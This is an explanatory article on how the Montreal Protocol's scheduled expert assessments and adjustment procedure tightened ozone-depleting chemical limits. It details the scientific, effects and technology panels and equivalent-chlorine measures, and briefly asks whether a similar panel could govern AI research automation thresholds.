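# How scheduled expert reviews tightened the Montreal Protocol, and whether a standing panel could do the same for AI research automation

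## The ozone treaty and its duty to review itself

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which states limit, and in most cases end, the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It entered into force on 1 January 1989. The United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, the official record of the treaty's status, lists 198 Parties (the states, plus the European Union, that have ratified it). The original text covered eight chemicals and required five of them to be cut by half. The treaty now limits nearly 100 chemicals, and Birmpili (2018), writing from its secretariat in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, put the reduction at 99 per cent of the historic baseline.

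The Montreal Protocol requires its Parties to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from standing expert panels. Between 1990 and 2016, following these reviews, the Parties moved phase-out dates earlier and limited additional chemicals. The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, called this "review and revise" process an essential element in saving the ozone layer. The sequence of events alone does not establish that causal claim. It also leaves open how the expert reports tightened the treaty and how much of the tightening would have happened without them.

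The other question is whether the same arrangement could work for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems. Governments could agree in advance on automation thresholds, which are levels of this automation at which agreed duties begin or tighten. They would then need someone to judge when AI systems had reached a threshold and whether it was still set at the right level. Birmpili left open whether the Protocol's structure can work outside environmental protection.

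### The chemicals and how the treaty counts them

The ozone layer filters out dangerous ultraviolet radiation from the sun. In 1974 F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were putting it at risk. CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then sets off a chain reaction that destroys ozone. Rowland and Molina estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012* (2012), a history by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The two chemists expected the loss of ozone to increase skin cancer and crop damage.

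Birmpili counts thousands of products in 240 sectors that relied on ozone-depleting chemicals. CFCs cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled hair sprays and asthma inhalers, filled the foam in mattresses and car dashboards, and cleaned electronic parts. Halons, a related family that contains bromine, protected computer centres, aircraft and ships from fire. Farmers fumigated crops with methyl bromide. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) went into many of the same products as CFCs, and the Parties at first classed them as "transitional substances" that users could adopt while moving away from CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came later, mainly to replace the chemicals that the Protocol was phasing out. They do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

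Some of these chemicals can do far more harm per kilogram than others, so a limit in plain tonnes would make little sense. The Protocol therefore gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of it relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The 1987 annex, reprinted in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), sets CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1.0, CFC-113 at 0.8 and CFC-115 at 0.6. The halons range from 3.0 to 10.0. A footnote describes these values as estimates, subject to periodic revision.

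Each Party multiplies the tonnage of every chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results within a group, with CFCs in one group and halons in another. A country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 thus has a calculated level of (1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400. It can consume more of one CFC by consuming less of another, but it cannot offset extra halon by cutting CFCs. "Consumption" means production plus imports minus exports, which a government can calculate from factory and customs records without tracing leaks from each refrigerator.

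### The limits of 1987

The negotiators froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then capped it at 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. They set only a freeze for halons, starting in 1992. They also limited production, but allowed an extra 10 or 15 per cent, partly to supply developing countries.

Under the 1987 terms, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year counted as an Article 5 Party and could delay each step by ten years. The halving due in 1998 would apply to it in 2008. Its cuts were measured from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower, so it could increase its use in the meantime, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

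Hardly anyone involved can have taken these numbers as final. The preamble names the elimination of the chemicals as the "ultimate objective", to be pursued as scientific knowledge develops, but the agreed cut was only half. In 1985, the year governments agreed the framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported the seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. In *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, a law review comment on the 1990 meeting, Talbot interprets the provision for periodic assessments as the drafters' response to that uncertainty. UNEP's Executive Director similarly told the working group that prepared the first changes, in a note, that governments had accepted partial control as the best instrument given the atmospheric science of September 1987.

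Technology was the other unknown. In the 1980s, Birmpili writes, substitutes for CFCs either did not exist or looked too costly or unworkable. In retrospect, UNEP finds, governments had underestimated both the cuts that the ozone layer needed and how fast industry could make them. Both errors favoured tighter limits, but nobody could count on that in 1987. The negotiators even allowed for the limits to be weakened. The 50 per cent cut would apply unless the Parties, in light of the expert assessments, decided otherwise by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of their total consumption.

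### Article 6, clause by clause

The duty to review takes up three sentences of the treaty, and almost every phrase in them matters.

The treaty set the first review for 1990, three years before the first cut in CFCs, so the Parties would reconsider the schedule of controls before most of it had taken effect.

"At least every four years thereafter" sets a maximum interval, so the Parties may review sooner, and in the early years they did. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004) lists major reports in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002. Because the reviews are scheduled, no government has to persuade the others to reopen the treaty.

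The Parties must assess the control measures "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". Because the information need only be "available", a Party cannot put off the review by pointing out that the science is incomplete. The assessment must also cover both how much harm the chemicals do and what it would take to stop using them, which governments often consider separately.

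At least one year before each assessment, the Parties must convene panels of experts in those fields and determine their composition and terms of reference, which set the questions the panels address. The panels reach their own conclusions and must report them through the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, within a year of being convened.

These deadlines are tight because proposals to change the limits on ozone-depleting substances must reach the Parties six months before the meeting that votes on them. If the Parties convened the panels only a year before that meeting and the panels used their full year, governments would have to submit their proposals halfway through the panels' work, without the final report. The first round avoided this because UNEP began the assessment process in 1988, before the Protocol was in force. The First Meeting of the Parties approved the panels in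 1989, and their reports came out the same year, well ahead of the decisions of June 1990.

Article 6 requires the Parties to hold an assessment, but not to change anything as a result. They could read the reports, keep every limit as it was, and still comply in full. The article also does not give the panels a vote or require them to recommend a date. The power to act on a review comes from Article 2.

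### Adjustment and amendment

Paragraph 9 of Article 2 lets the Parties make adjustments to the limits on chemicals already under control, and these bind every Party without new ratification. "Based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6", the Parties may change the scope, amount and timing of reductions. They may also correct the ozone-depleting potentials, and a higher potential reduces the tonnage that a given limit allows. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* extended the power to global warming potentials, the corresponding weights for greenhouse gases.

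An amendment can do more than an adjustment, such as add chemicals or duties or rewrite the procedure itself, but it binds only the Parties that ratify it. The Parties could bring forward the end of CFCs by adjustment because CFCs were listed in the 1987 annex, but they could not restrict methyl chloroform, a common solvent, that way until an amendment had added it to the list.

The Parties must make every effort to reach consensus on an adjustment before they may vote on it. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the Parties present and voting, and those Parties had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few heavy users could therefore block any change. UNEP says the Parties revised the rule in 1990 because it gave the largest users undue power. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* removed the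 consumption test. It kept the two-thirds requirement and added two more, a majority of the Article 5 Parties, which are developing countries, and a majority of all the others. This gave each group a veto.

As of 2012 the Parties had taken every decision by consensus and had never needed either voting rule. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a delegation that expects to lose a vote has less reason to hold out. However, a record of only consensus decisions cannot show how often that happened.

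Once the Parties adopt an adjustment, the depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official text) notifies every Party, and the change takes effect six months later unless the decision provides otherwise. A Party that dislikes the result has little recourse, because the Protocol allows no reservations and a Party cannot withdraw until four years after it has taken on the first limits. Withdrawal then takes a further year to take effect.

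### Review without the power to adjust

If the negotiators had written Article 6 but left out the adjustment power, the panels would still have reported and the Parties would still have met, but every earlier deadline would have required an amendment that national governments had to ratify. The London meeting of June 1990 gives a fair idea of the difference, because the Parties used both adjustment and amendment there in the same week, based on the same reports.

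The London adjustments tightened the limits on CFCs and halons. The depositary sent them out on 7 September 1990, and they bound every Party on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting. The London Amendment, which added new chemicals, needed twenty ratifications. A notice from the United Nations (1990) in mid-November recorded acceptances by Canada and New Zealand. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, but only for the states that had ratified it. By 31 July 1993, 65 Parties had done so, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). By then the Parties had adopted further changes at Copenhagen. If each new CFC date had depended on ratification, states would have faced different phase-out dates in the same year, depending on which amendments they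 had ratified. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* records that the four amendments of the 1990s achieved universal ratification only in 2014.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of adjustment. The London Amendment also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and a legislature may well take longer to approve new chemicals and new funding than an earlier date. Slow ratification does not necessarily mean slow reductions either. Article 2 lets any Party go further than the treaty requires, and UNEP reports that most Parties met most of the phase-out goals well ahead of schedule. The amendment also put some pressure on states to accept its limits, since it treated a state that had not accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. Willing governments could have acted without the adjustment power, so it made a difference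 mainly for reluctant ones, whose obligations changed on the same day as everyone else's.

It also required any adjustment to be based on an expert assessment. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) prints the London decision, which opens by stating that the Parties acted on the basis of Article 6 assessments. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal at the Nineteenth Meeting* (2007) uses the same wording, seventeen years after London. Such statements are weak evidence that the reports persuaded anyone, since the treaty requires adjustments to have that basis.

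### The panels and the rounds

The work began with four panels, but the Parties merged the technical and economic panels after the London meeting, leaving three. The Scientific Assessment Panel (the scientific panel) reports on the state and chemistry of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (the effects panel) covers harm to health, ecosystems and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP (the technology panel), reports on substitutes, costs and feasible dates. It relies on subgroups called technical options committees, which each cover one use of the chemicals, such as refrigeration or foams. Their members are volunteers from government, industry and civil society.

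From 1990 to 2016 the Parties changed the limits in seven rounds, four of which produced both an adjustment and an amendment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat lists the dates the changes took effect through the Beijing round, but its handbooks differ on the Copenhagen adjustments, with 22 September in the 1993 edition and 23 September in the 2003 edition. The date for the 2007 adjustments comes from IISD (2008), a policy institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016) sets a 2019 start for the Kigali amendment, except for its changes to the trade rules.

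| Date of meeting | Place | Legal form | Entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27–29 June 1990 | London | Adjustment | 7 March 1991 |
| 27–29 June 1990 | London | Amendment | 10 August 1992 |
| 23–25 November 1992 | Copenhagen | Adjustment | 23 September 1993 |
| 23–25 November 1992 | Copenhagen | Amendment | 14 June 1994 |
| 5–7 December 1995 | Vienna | Adjustment | 5 August 1996 |
| 15–17 September 1997 | Montreal | Adjustment | 4 June 1998 |
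| 15–17 September 1997 | Montreal | Amendment | 10 November 1999 |
| 29 November–3 December 1999 | Beijing | Adjustment | 28 July 2000 |
| 29 November–3 December 1999 | Beijing | Amendment | 25 February 2002 |
| 17–21 September 2007 | Montreal | Adjustment | 14 May 2008 |
| 10–15 October 2016 | Kigali | Amendment | 1 January 2019 |

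## Measuring the harm: the scientific and effects panels

The Parties can adjust the limits only on the basis of an expert assessment, so the procedure depends on governments believing what the experts report about the damage. In the ten years after Rowland and Molina's proposal, governments had several reports, but none that all of them trusted.

### From rival reports to a joint assessment

The US National Academy of Sciences, NASA, the British Department of the Environment and the European Commission all assessed the CFC risk in the 1970s and early 1980s. So did a committee that coordinated ozone work for UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a review of how such reports succeed or fail, describes them all as conventional small-panel studies. The American and British panels consisted of their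 own countries' scientists. The Council judged that none of the studies had the legitimacy and credibility that an international agreement needed.

The trouble was partly scientific. Early research confirmed Rowland and Molina's main points, but reliable estimates required better measurements of reaction speeds and trace gases, better models and more computing power. Until scientists had these, separate panels could reach different estimates in good faith, and a government that disliked another country's estimate could dismiss it as that country's view.

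The separate efforts gradually converged, and the 1985 assessment involved hundreds of scientists from many countries. WMO, UNEP, the British Department of the Environment, the German federal environment agency and three US government agencies sponsored it jointly. The assessment critically reviewed the latest research and was then peer-reviewed. It was written mainly for specialists and had no executive summary, but the negotiators of 1987 used it as their scientific basis.

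Joint sponsorship made the report hard to dismiss as foreign. A British environment minister who rejected it would have been rejecting a study their own department had sponsored.

The scientists still had only predictions. According to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels* (1999), they expected growing emissions to cause substantial ozone losses in later decades, which would take decades or centuries to reverse. This suggests that governments were responding in part to who had written the report and how. But a decade of research had also strengthened the predictions, and news of the Antarctic ozone hole came out in the same year, so it is hard to say how much of the trust came from joint authorship.

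### How the scientific panel writes its report

The Protocol turned this one-off exercise into a standing arrangement. In 1989 the Parties adopted terms of reference for the panels, which UNEP's *Annex VI* reproduces. They asked the scientific panel for four chapters of 50 to 100 pages each (an introduction, polar ozone, global trends and model predictions) and a ten-page executive summary that policymakers could understand. They wanted the best-qualified experts and the widest possible geographical balance. They left the choice of individuals to an executive committee of the panel's chairmen, who also had to write the executive summary.

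By the late 1990s the panel had a regular routine. Four co-chairs planned the scope of the report and chose its authors, with advice from a steering group of researchers assembled for that round. The co-chairs then met the lead authors to coordinate the chapters and plan the first drafts, and a much larger group of researchers contributed information. Several reviewers commented on each chapter by post. Finally, the panel met for a week to review the report, agree on the conclusions of every chapter and finish the executive summary. The 1998 assessment took two years, ran to about 750 pages and involved 304 researchers from 35 countries.

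The week-long meeting probably matters more than its place at the end of the process suggests. When a reviewer objects by post, the chapter's authors can answer in private, but at the meeting they have to settle the wording with colleagues who know the same data. Governments needed an overall judgement more than another survey of results, and the National Research Council credits the panel's leaders with getting often reluctant scientists to give one, even where it went beyond the published literature.

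The panel still works in much the same way. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which helps produce the assessments, set out a timetable of more than two years for the 2026 round. The lead authors met the steering committee in York in April 2025 to discuss rough drafts. The timetable then scheduled external reviews for autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for journals to accept every paper the report cited. The panel met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July.

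NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists two co-chairs from the United States, one from Britain and one from Rwanda. It puts the executive summary at 55 pages, whereas the Parties had wanted ten in 1989. The full report is due at the end of the year, so governments have the summary some months before they can check it against the chapters. The co-chairs also bring emerging scientific issues to the Meetings of the Parties, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

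### What governments may and may not change

The Parties decide which questions the panel answers, and in 1989 they also set the report's chapters, length and deadline. Regular discussions with the panel's leaders let them steer the next report towards the decisions they expect to make.

Governments do not control the panels' answers, as the 1989 terms contain no step at which they approve or amend the text. Once the four original panels had finished, a working group of the Parties was to consolidate their reports and prepare recommendations. Governments could argue about the recommendations, but by then the scientists had completed their own report. The National Research Council describes the panels' autonomy as "extreme" and notes that their leaders had unusual authority over who took part, how the panels worked and even their exact scope.

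The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 partly on the ozone model, gives governments a much larger role. They elect its leaders, approve each report's outline, nominate authors and comment on drafts. They then meet in plenary to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists who coordinated the chapters attend to keep the summary consistent with the full report.

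The climate procedure has some merit, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to disown it later, whereas no government has put its name to the ozone panel's conclusions. But every delegation at an approval session has a chance to soften a sentence it dislikes, and the National Research Council reports that the political negotiations have raised doubts about the IPCC's credibility among scientists. The ozone panel avoids this, but its reports depend almost entirely on their authors' standing. That may be easier to sustain when relatively few governments and firms are closely involved, which the Council considers one of the ozone panels' advantages.

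Governments have no veto over the panel's text, but they could still weaken the panel by withdrawing people and money. Treaty funds cover travel for participants from developing countries, while individual governments support the work of their own scientists and the publication of the reports. The two American co-chairs of the 2026 assessment work for NOAA and NASA.

### The effects panel

The scientific panel's work ends with the extra ultraviolet radiation that reaches the ground, and the effects panel assesses what that radiation does. The effects panel is smaller. In the late 1990s it had 25 members, mostly university and institute scientists who studied how light affects living things and chemicals. The members write the chapters themselves, sometimes with co-authors for special topics, and review one another's work. They then send the draft to outside reviewers and take joint responsibility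 for the result. The 1998 assessment took a year, filled about 200 pages and involved 102 researchers from 31 countries, with 70 external reviewers.

By 1990 the panel had reported that ultraviolet radiation causes cataracts, suppresses the immune system, harms plankton and breaks down plastics, and that about half of the plants studied grew less under it. For the next round, the panel estimated that a sustained 10 per cent loss of ozone would lead to 26 per cent more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer.

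The effects panel could rarely be that exact. In its 1998 findings, it estimated that extra cases of cataracts would peak around 2035 and extra cases of skin cancer around 2060, long after the peak in ozone loss, because these diseases take decades to develop. It could give no comparable forecast for forests, crops or fisheries. Its members have to cover many fields with little overlap, some of them less mature than atmospheric chemistry. The National Research Council found no evidence that their findings had ever swayed a policy debate. Negotiators could not add up lost plankton and extra cataracts to compare two treaty proposals, so they needed a measure closer to the chemicals themselves.

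### Equivalent chlorine

Equivalent chlorine is a single figure for the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone. Its technical form, effective equivalent stratospheric chlorine (EESC), dates from 1995. Newman, Daniel and colleagues (2007), in *A new formulation of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)*, define it in this way:

EESC = a × [ sum of (n × f × ρ) for chlorine + α × sum of (n × f × ρ) for bromine ]

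- n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in one molecule of the gas.
- ρ (rho) is the amount of the gas in the stratosphere, in parts per trillion (ppt), or molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air. Scientists measure it at ground level and allow for the journey upwards. In the older and simpler version of the calculation the journey takes three years, so the figure for 2003 uses ground measurements from 2000.
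- f is the fractional release, the share of the gas that has broken down by that time. An intact CFC molecule does no harm to ozone, so only this share counts.
- α (alpha) is the weight of a bromine atom relative to a chlorine atom.
- a is a scaling constant, which Newman and colleagues set to 1.

Newman and colleagues use a bromine weight of 60. A bromine atom destroys much more ozone than a chlorine atom because bromine spends more of its time in the stratosphere in chemically active forms. The weight is an estimate that scientists have revised, and the IPCC earlier used 45. The true value also varies with altitude, latitude and the other gases present. *Reformulating the bromine alpha factor and equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)* (Klobas, Weisenstein and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version that accounts for future changes in climate.

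The table illustrates the formula with three gases. It uses ground measurements for 2000 and release fractions for air that has spent an average of three years in the stratosphere, both from Newman and colleagues.

| Gas | Atoms per molecule | Release fraction | Amount (ppt) | Calculation | Equivalent chlorine (ppt) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-11 | 3 chlorine | 0.47 | 262.6 | 3 × 0.47 × 262.6 | 370 |
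| CFC-12 | 2 chlorine | 0.23 | 538.0 | 2 × 0.23 × 538.0 | 247 |
| Halon-1211 | 1 chlorine, 1 bromine | 0.62 | 4.0 | (1 × 0.62 × 4.0) + 60 × (1 × 0.62 × 4.0) | 151 |

CFC-11, CFC-12 and halon-1211 together contribute roughly 770 ppt. CFC-12 is twice as abundant as CFC-11 but contributes less, because it has fewer chlorine atoms and breaks down more slowly. Halon-1211 is only about 1/65 as abundant as CFC-11 but contributes two-fifths as much, almost entirely through its bromine. *The NOAA Ozone Depleting Gas Index* (Montzka, Dutton and Vimont, 2024) gives very similar figures for the two CFCs in 2000 (367 ppt for CFC-11 and 249 ppt for CFC-12), and a total of about 1,850 ppt for all the gases it tracks.

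The benchmark for recovery is the 1980 level, which is about 1,200 ppt for the middle latitudes. Scientists chose that year because the Antarctic ozone hole became readily detectable around then. Chlorine and bromine were already destroying some ozone before 1980, so the benchmark is a convention and does not mark the start of the harm. Another possible benchmark was two parts per billion of chlorine, and in 1990 the US Congress asked NASA and NOAA to report when the atmosphere would return to that level.

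By the start of 2024, equivalent chlorine had fallen 55 per cent of the way from its peak to the 1980 level over the middle latitudes, but only 28 per cent over Antarctica. The Antarctic air has been in the stratosphere for about five and a half years, so nearly all of the CFCs in it have broken down and recent cuts have not yet had their full effect. Montzka and colleagues expect equivalent chlorine to return to the 1980 level around 2045 over the middle latitudes and around 2070 over Antarctica.

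### One curve for each option

The scientific panel could use this formula to graph the effect of any proposed set of limits. It estimated how much of each gas would reach the air in future years if the Parties adopted the proposal, then calculated and plotted the equivalent chlorine for each year. It later drew one curve for each round of changes to the treaty.

Negotiators could compare the curves by when each returned to the 1980 level, or by the area between the curve and that level until then. The area matters because illnesses such as skin cancer result from many years of exposure, so a moderate excess of chlorine that lasts for decades can do as much harm as a short, high peak.

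For both comparisons, Newman and colleagues point out, the figures only have to be proportional to the real amounts of chlorine and bromine. If every value is 20 per cent too high, the 1980 level is also 20 per cent too high, so each curve still returns to it in the same year and the areas keep the same ratio to one another. Scientists could therefore go on disagreeing about the exact amount of active chlorine, or about how much ozone it would destroy at each latitude, while negotiators compared proposals. Once the panel had established that the chemicals destroy ozone and that ozone loss does harm, it could use equivalent chlorine above the benchmark as the measure of risk. The National Research Council considers this perhaps the most important advance in avoiding political trouble over uncertainty.

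The 1998 assessment compared further cuts in this way. It calculated how much of the ozone loss still to come, up to the return to the 1980 level, each option would avoid relative to the limits agreed in 1997. UNEP's synthesis includes these five:

| Option | Future ozone loss avoided |
| --- | --- |
| End all halon-1211 emissions in 2000 | 9% |
| End all halon-1301 emissions in 2000 | 7% |
| End all HCFC emissions in 2004 | 5% |
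| End all production of CFCs and carbon tetrachloride in 2004 | 2.5% |
| End all production of methyl bromide in 2004 | about 1% |

A government could see from the table that no remaining option would make a large difference and that the two halons offered the most. However, the rows are not quite equivalent. Three of them end emissions, which would mean stopping leaks from every existing fire extinguisher and refrigerator, while the other two end only production and let old equipment go on leaking. A reader who ignored this difference would underrate the two production options. The table also leaves out feasibility, on which the technology panel commented separately.

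The method also left some scientific disputes unresolved. An error that affects all the gases equally cancels out, but an error in the bromine weight changes how they compare. With a weight of 45 instead of 60, halon-1211 in the worked example would contribute 114 ppt instead of 151, while the two CFCs would stay the same. Any option that cut halons would then look less attractive next to one that cut CFCs. Something similar happened with methyl bromide in 1998, when the scientific panel lowered its ozone-depleting potential from 0.6 to 0.4, mainly because the oceans and land seemed to remove more of it from the air than scientists had thought in 1994.

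The panel still expresses options in this way. According to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), ending emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals from their use as raw materials for other products would bring forward the mid-latitude return to the 1980 level by almost four years.

### Weaknesses in the assessments

The National Research Council's main criticism in 2007 was that the panels treated uncertainty inconsistently, both between panels and within a single one. When one chapter calls an increase in eye disease "likely" and another "expects" chlorine to peak by a certain year, a reader cannot tell whether the two words mean the same odds. By then the IPCC had a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" meant a probability of more than 90 per cent, although the Council found the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty uneven too.

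The 1999 synthesis projected that ozone-depleting substances would return to their earlier level by "about 2050" if all governments complied and other conditions stayed the same, but it gave no range. Newman and colleagues later calculated 2041 for the middle latitudes, with a 95 per cent range from 2028 to 2049, and 2067 for Antarctica, with a range from 2056 to 2078. A four-year gain from choosing one option over another is not negligible, even though both ranges span more than twenty years. Most of the error shifts the projections for both options in the same direction, so the gap between them is probably more certain than either date. The assessments would have been more useful to negotiators if they had consistently given ranges for both the return dates and the gaps between options.

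The assessments have since become more explicit about confidence, at least in places. The 2022 executive summary, which NOAA publishes, gives "low confidence" to the limited evidence that ozone has recovered outside the Antarctic region since 1996.

Equivalent chlorine also has gaps. The NOAA index leaves out short-lived chlorine compounds that the Protocol does not control, such as dichloromethane, even though some of them have increased substantially. Montzka and colleagues estimate that these compounds contribute about a third as much atmospheric chlorine as HCFCs do. The index also omits carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, which will affect how quickly the ozone layer recovers. A government that tracked only this index could see steady progress while an uncontrolled gas was slowing the recovery.

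The Council also complained that the scientific panel was putting more effort into its reports than the Parties needed. In 1989 the Parties had asked only for the knowledge gained since the Protocol was adopted, but the panel kept producing comprehensive reports, and each added less to the Parties' decisions than the one before. The panel has not cut back much since. Hundreds of experts contributed to or reviewed the 2026 assessment, and its subjects now include HFCs and the ozone effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere.

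## Finding feasible cuts: the technology panel

The scientific panel's curves showed governments what an earlier phase-out would gain, but not whether their refrigerator makers and electronics firms could manage one. Two American studies had tackled that question in 1979, one by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and the other by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Both drew on industry surveys and interviews. Rand concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent, and the Academy's committee put the limit at 50 per cent.

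According to both studies, a larger cut was impossible at any price. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, describes them in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2002), an essay on what climate negotiators could learn from the ozone treaty. By then, the treaty had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent.

Expert opinion in 1979 varied widely, but both studies supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. The engineers who knew most about the alternatives worked for companies that did not want controls, and advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to contradict them. Parson finds this pattern in most attempts to assess how an industry could pollute less. Firms usually decline to take part. If political pressure makes that risky, they give advice too vague to use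 or defend the status quo.

Honest engineers could also have given low estimates, because few users had much reason to look for a replacement while CFCs were legal. A better assessment would have to persuade engineers to share what they knew and give them a reason to find out more.

### Engineers from the firms that used CFCs

UNEP organised the panels hastily in late 1988, under pressure to tighten a treaty that was barely a year old. The haste left the technology panel's organisers free to choose their own members and methods. They quickly decided that most of the expertise they needed was in private companies. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes a worldwide search for engineers, scientists, regulators and business leaders to serve as volunteers. Stephen Andersen helped to run both the search and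 the panel, so this is an insider's account.

The organisers gave each main use of the chemicals its own working group, which became the technical options committees. An engineer who insulated refrigerators with foam could discuss foam with others who did the same, without having to take a position on the whole treaty.

Most of the panel's members came from companies that used the chemicals. The rest came from industry associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. CFC producers had no experts on it at first, because negotiators distrusted the producers after years of obstruction. The exclusion was contentious and ended in 1990, after the first assessment.

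The distinction between users and producers makes sense. A refrigerator company can keep selling refrigerators if it switches to a coolant other than CFC-12, but the company that makes CFC-12 loses a product. Chemical producers presumably knew the most about new chemicals that might replace CFCs, though, so the first assessment must have lost some expertise by leaving them out.

The working groups met in confidence, worked quickly and informally, and did not send their reports out for peer review. The National Research Council explains that the organisers relied on members to challenge one another's self-serving claims. Suppose a supplier told the solvents group that its new fluid cleaned circuit boards as well as CFC-113 did. The group might include a rival who sold water-based cleaning and an electronics manufacturer who had tried both. Either would have a reason to expose an exaggeration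 and could do so faster than an outside reviewer.

Members' interests also conflicted over timing. Companies that sold alternatives wanted a fast transition, while users would bear the cost if it came too fast. Almost every group still reached a consensus, and the few groups that did not included the minority's view in their reports.

In an arrangement like this, members can catch a claim that benefits one of them at another's expense, but they are much less likely to catch an error that suits them all. Confidential meetings also make such an error harder for outsiders to notice.

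Parson considers the panel a striking success. It often reported that users could cut ozone-depleting chemicals further and faster than people had believed, and its estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Its few critics called it too timid about as often as too bold.

The panel's accuracy is hard to interpret, however, because its members helped bring about the cuts they judged feasible. They solved technical problems during their meetings, then returned to their industries and urged others to adopt the solutions. Conversely, if governments had accepted Rand's estimate of 25 per cent in 1979 and asked for nothing more, firms would have had little reason to look for ways to cut more, and the estimate might have seemed correct for years.

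### Halon 1301 in aircraft

The fire suppression committee's current work on aircraft shows how a committee handles a single use. Aircraft rely on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo compartments. The Parties have ended its production for such uses, apart from any exemptions they grant, so operators depend on a shrinking stock of recovered and recycled halon.

The committee presented its findings to governments in Bangkok in July 2026. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the committee knew of no new fire-fighting agents under active development. The European Union and the United States have both approved an existing candidate, a chemical called 2-BTP. The EU said that alternatives were already available for handheld extinguishers. But under broad definitions 2-BTP is a PFAS, one of a large family of fluorinated chemicals that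 several governments are moving to restrict. Aircraft companies will not commit to it unless they are sure they can use it for the next 12 to 25 years.

The committee expects the supply of halon 1301 to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will rely on it for at least another 50 years. Even if the supply lasts until 2039, that leaves a gap of about 37 years.

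These estimates are much more useful to a government than a statement that halon is difficult to replace. They also suggest that reducing leaks from aircraft would make the stock last longer and allow more time to develop an alternative for cargo compartments. Australia also concluded from them that countries should stop destroying old halon they could still reclaim.

Substitution is further along in asthma inhalers, many of which use HFC propellants. Companies are developing two replacements that warm the climate less. An inhaler using one of them, HFO-1234ze(E), is already on sale in Britain, and regulators in Australia, Europe and New Zealand have approved inhalers that use it. The medical and chemicals committee still listed price, regulatory approval and patients' acceptance as obstacles, and it warned that even small price changes could hurt patients in developing countries. A substitute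 can work well and still not be feasible everywhere, so the committees could not base their judgements, including the phase-out dates they offered in 1989 and 1991, on chemistry alone.

### Why companies sent good people

Companies lent the technology panel their best engineers, even though those engineers were expensive and the panel could recommend tighter limits on the companies' own products. Parson argues that companies did so because they got something in return.

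Most of all, firms that depended on CFCs needed help to meet the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987. Countries that still used CFCs in aerosol sprays could make much of that cut there, because sprays were the one large use in which CFCs were easy to replace. The United States and some others had already replaced them, so their cuts had to come from refrigeration, foams and solvents. Many governments and campaigners were also calling for tighter limits. Firms had to find substitutes soon, and a working group had more expertise on a given use than even the largest firm.

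The working groups also had antitrust protection. Competitors who meet privately to discuss which technology to adopt may be accused of collusion, but they could discuss it safely in an official group.

Members learned which uses were proving difficult and which substitutes were promising, which helped their employers predict the market and find customers. The engineers themselves gained prestige and a chance to work with their best counterparts at rival firms. That attraction grew as the panel's reputation improved. Parson still ranks regulation as the first motive for companies to take part. It brought them in at the start and remained important through ten years of assessments.

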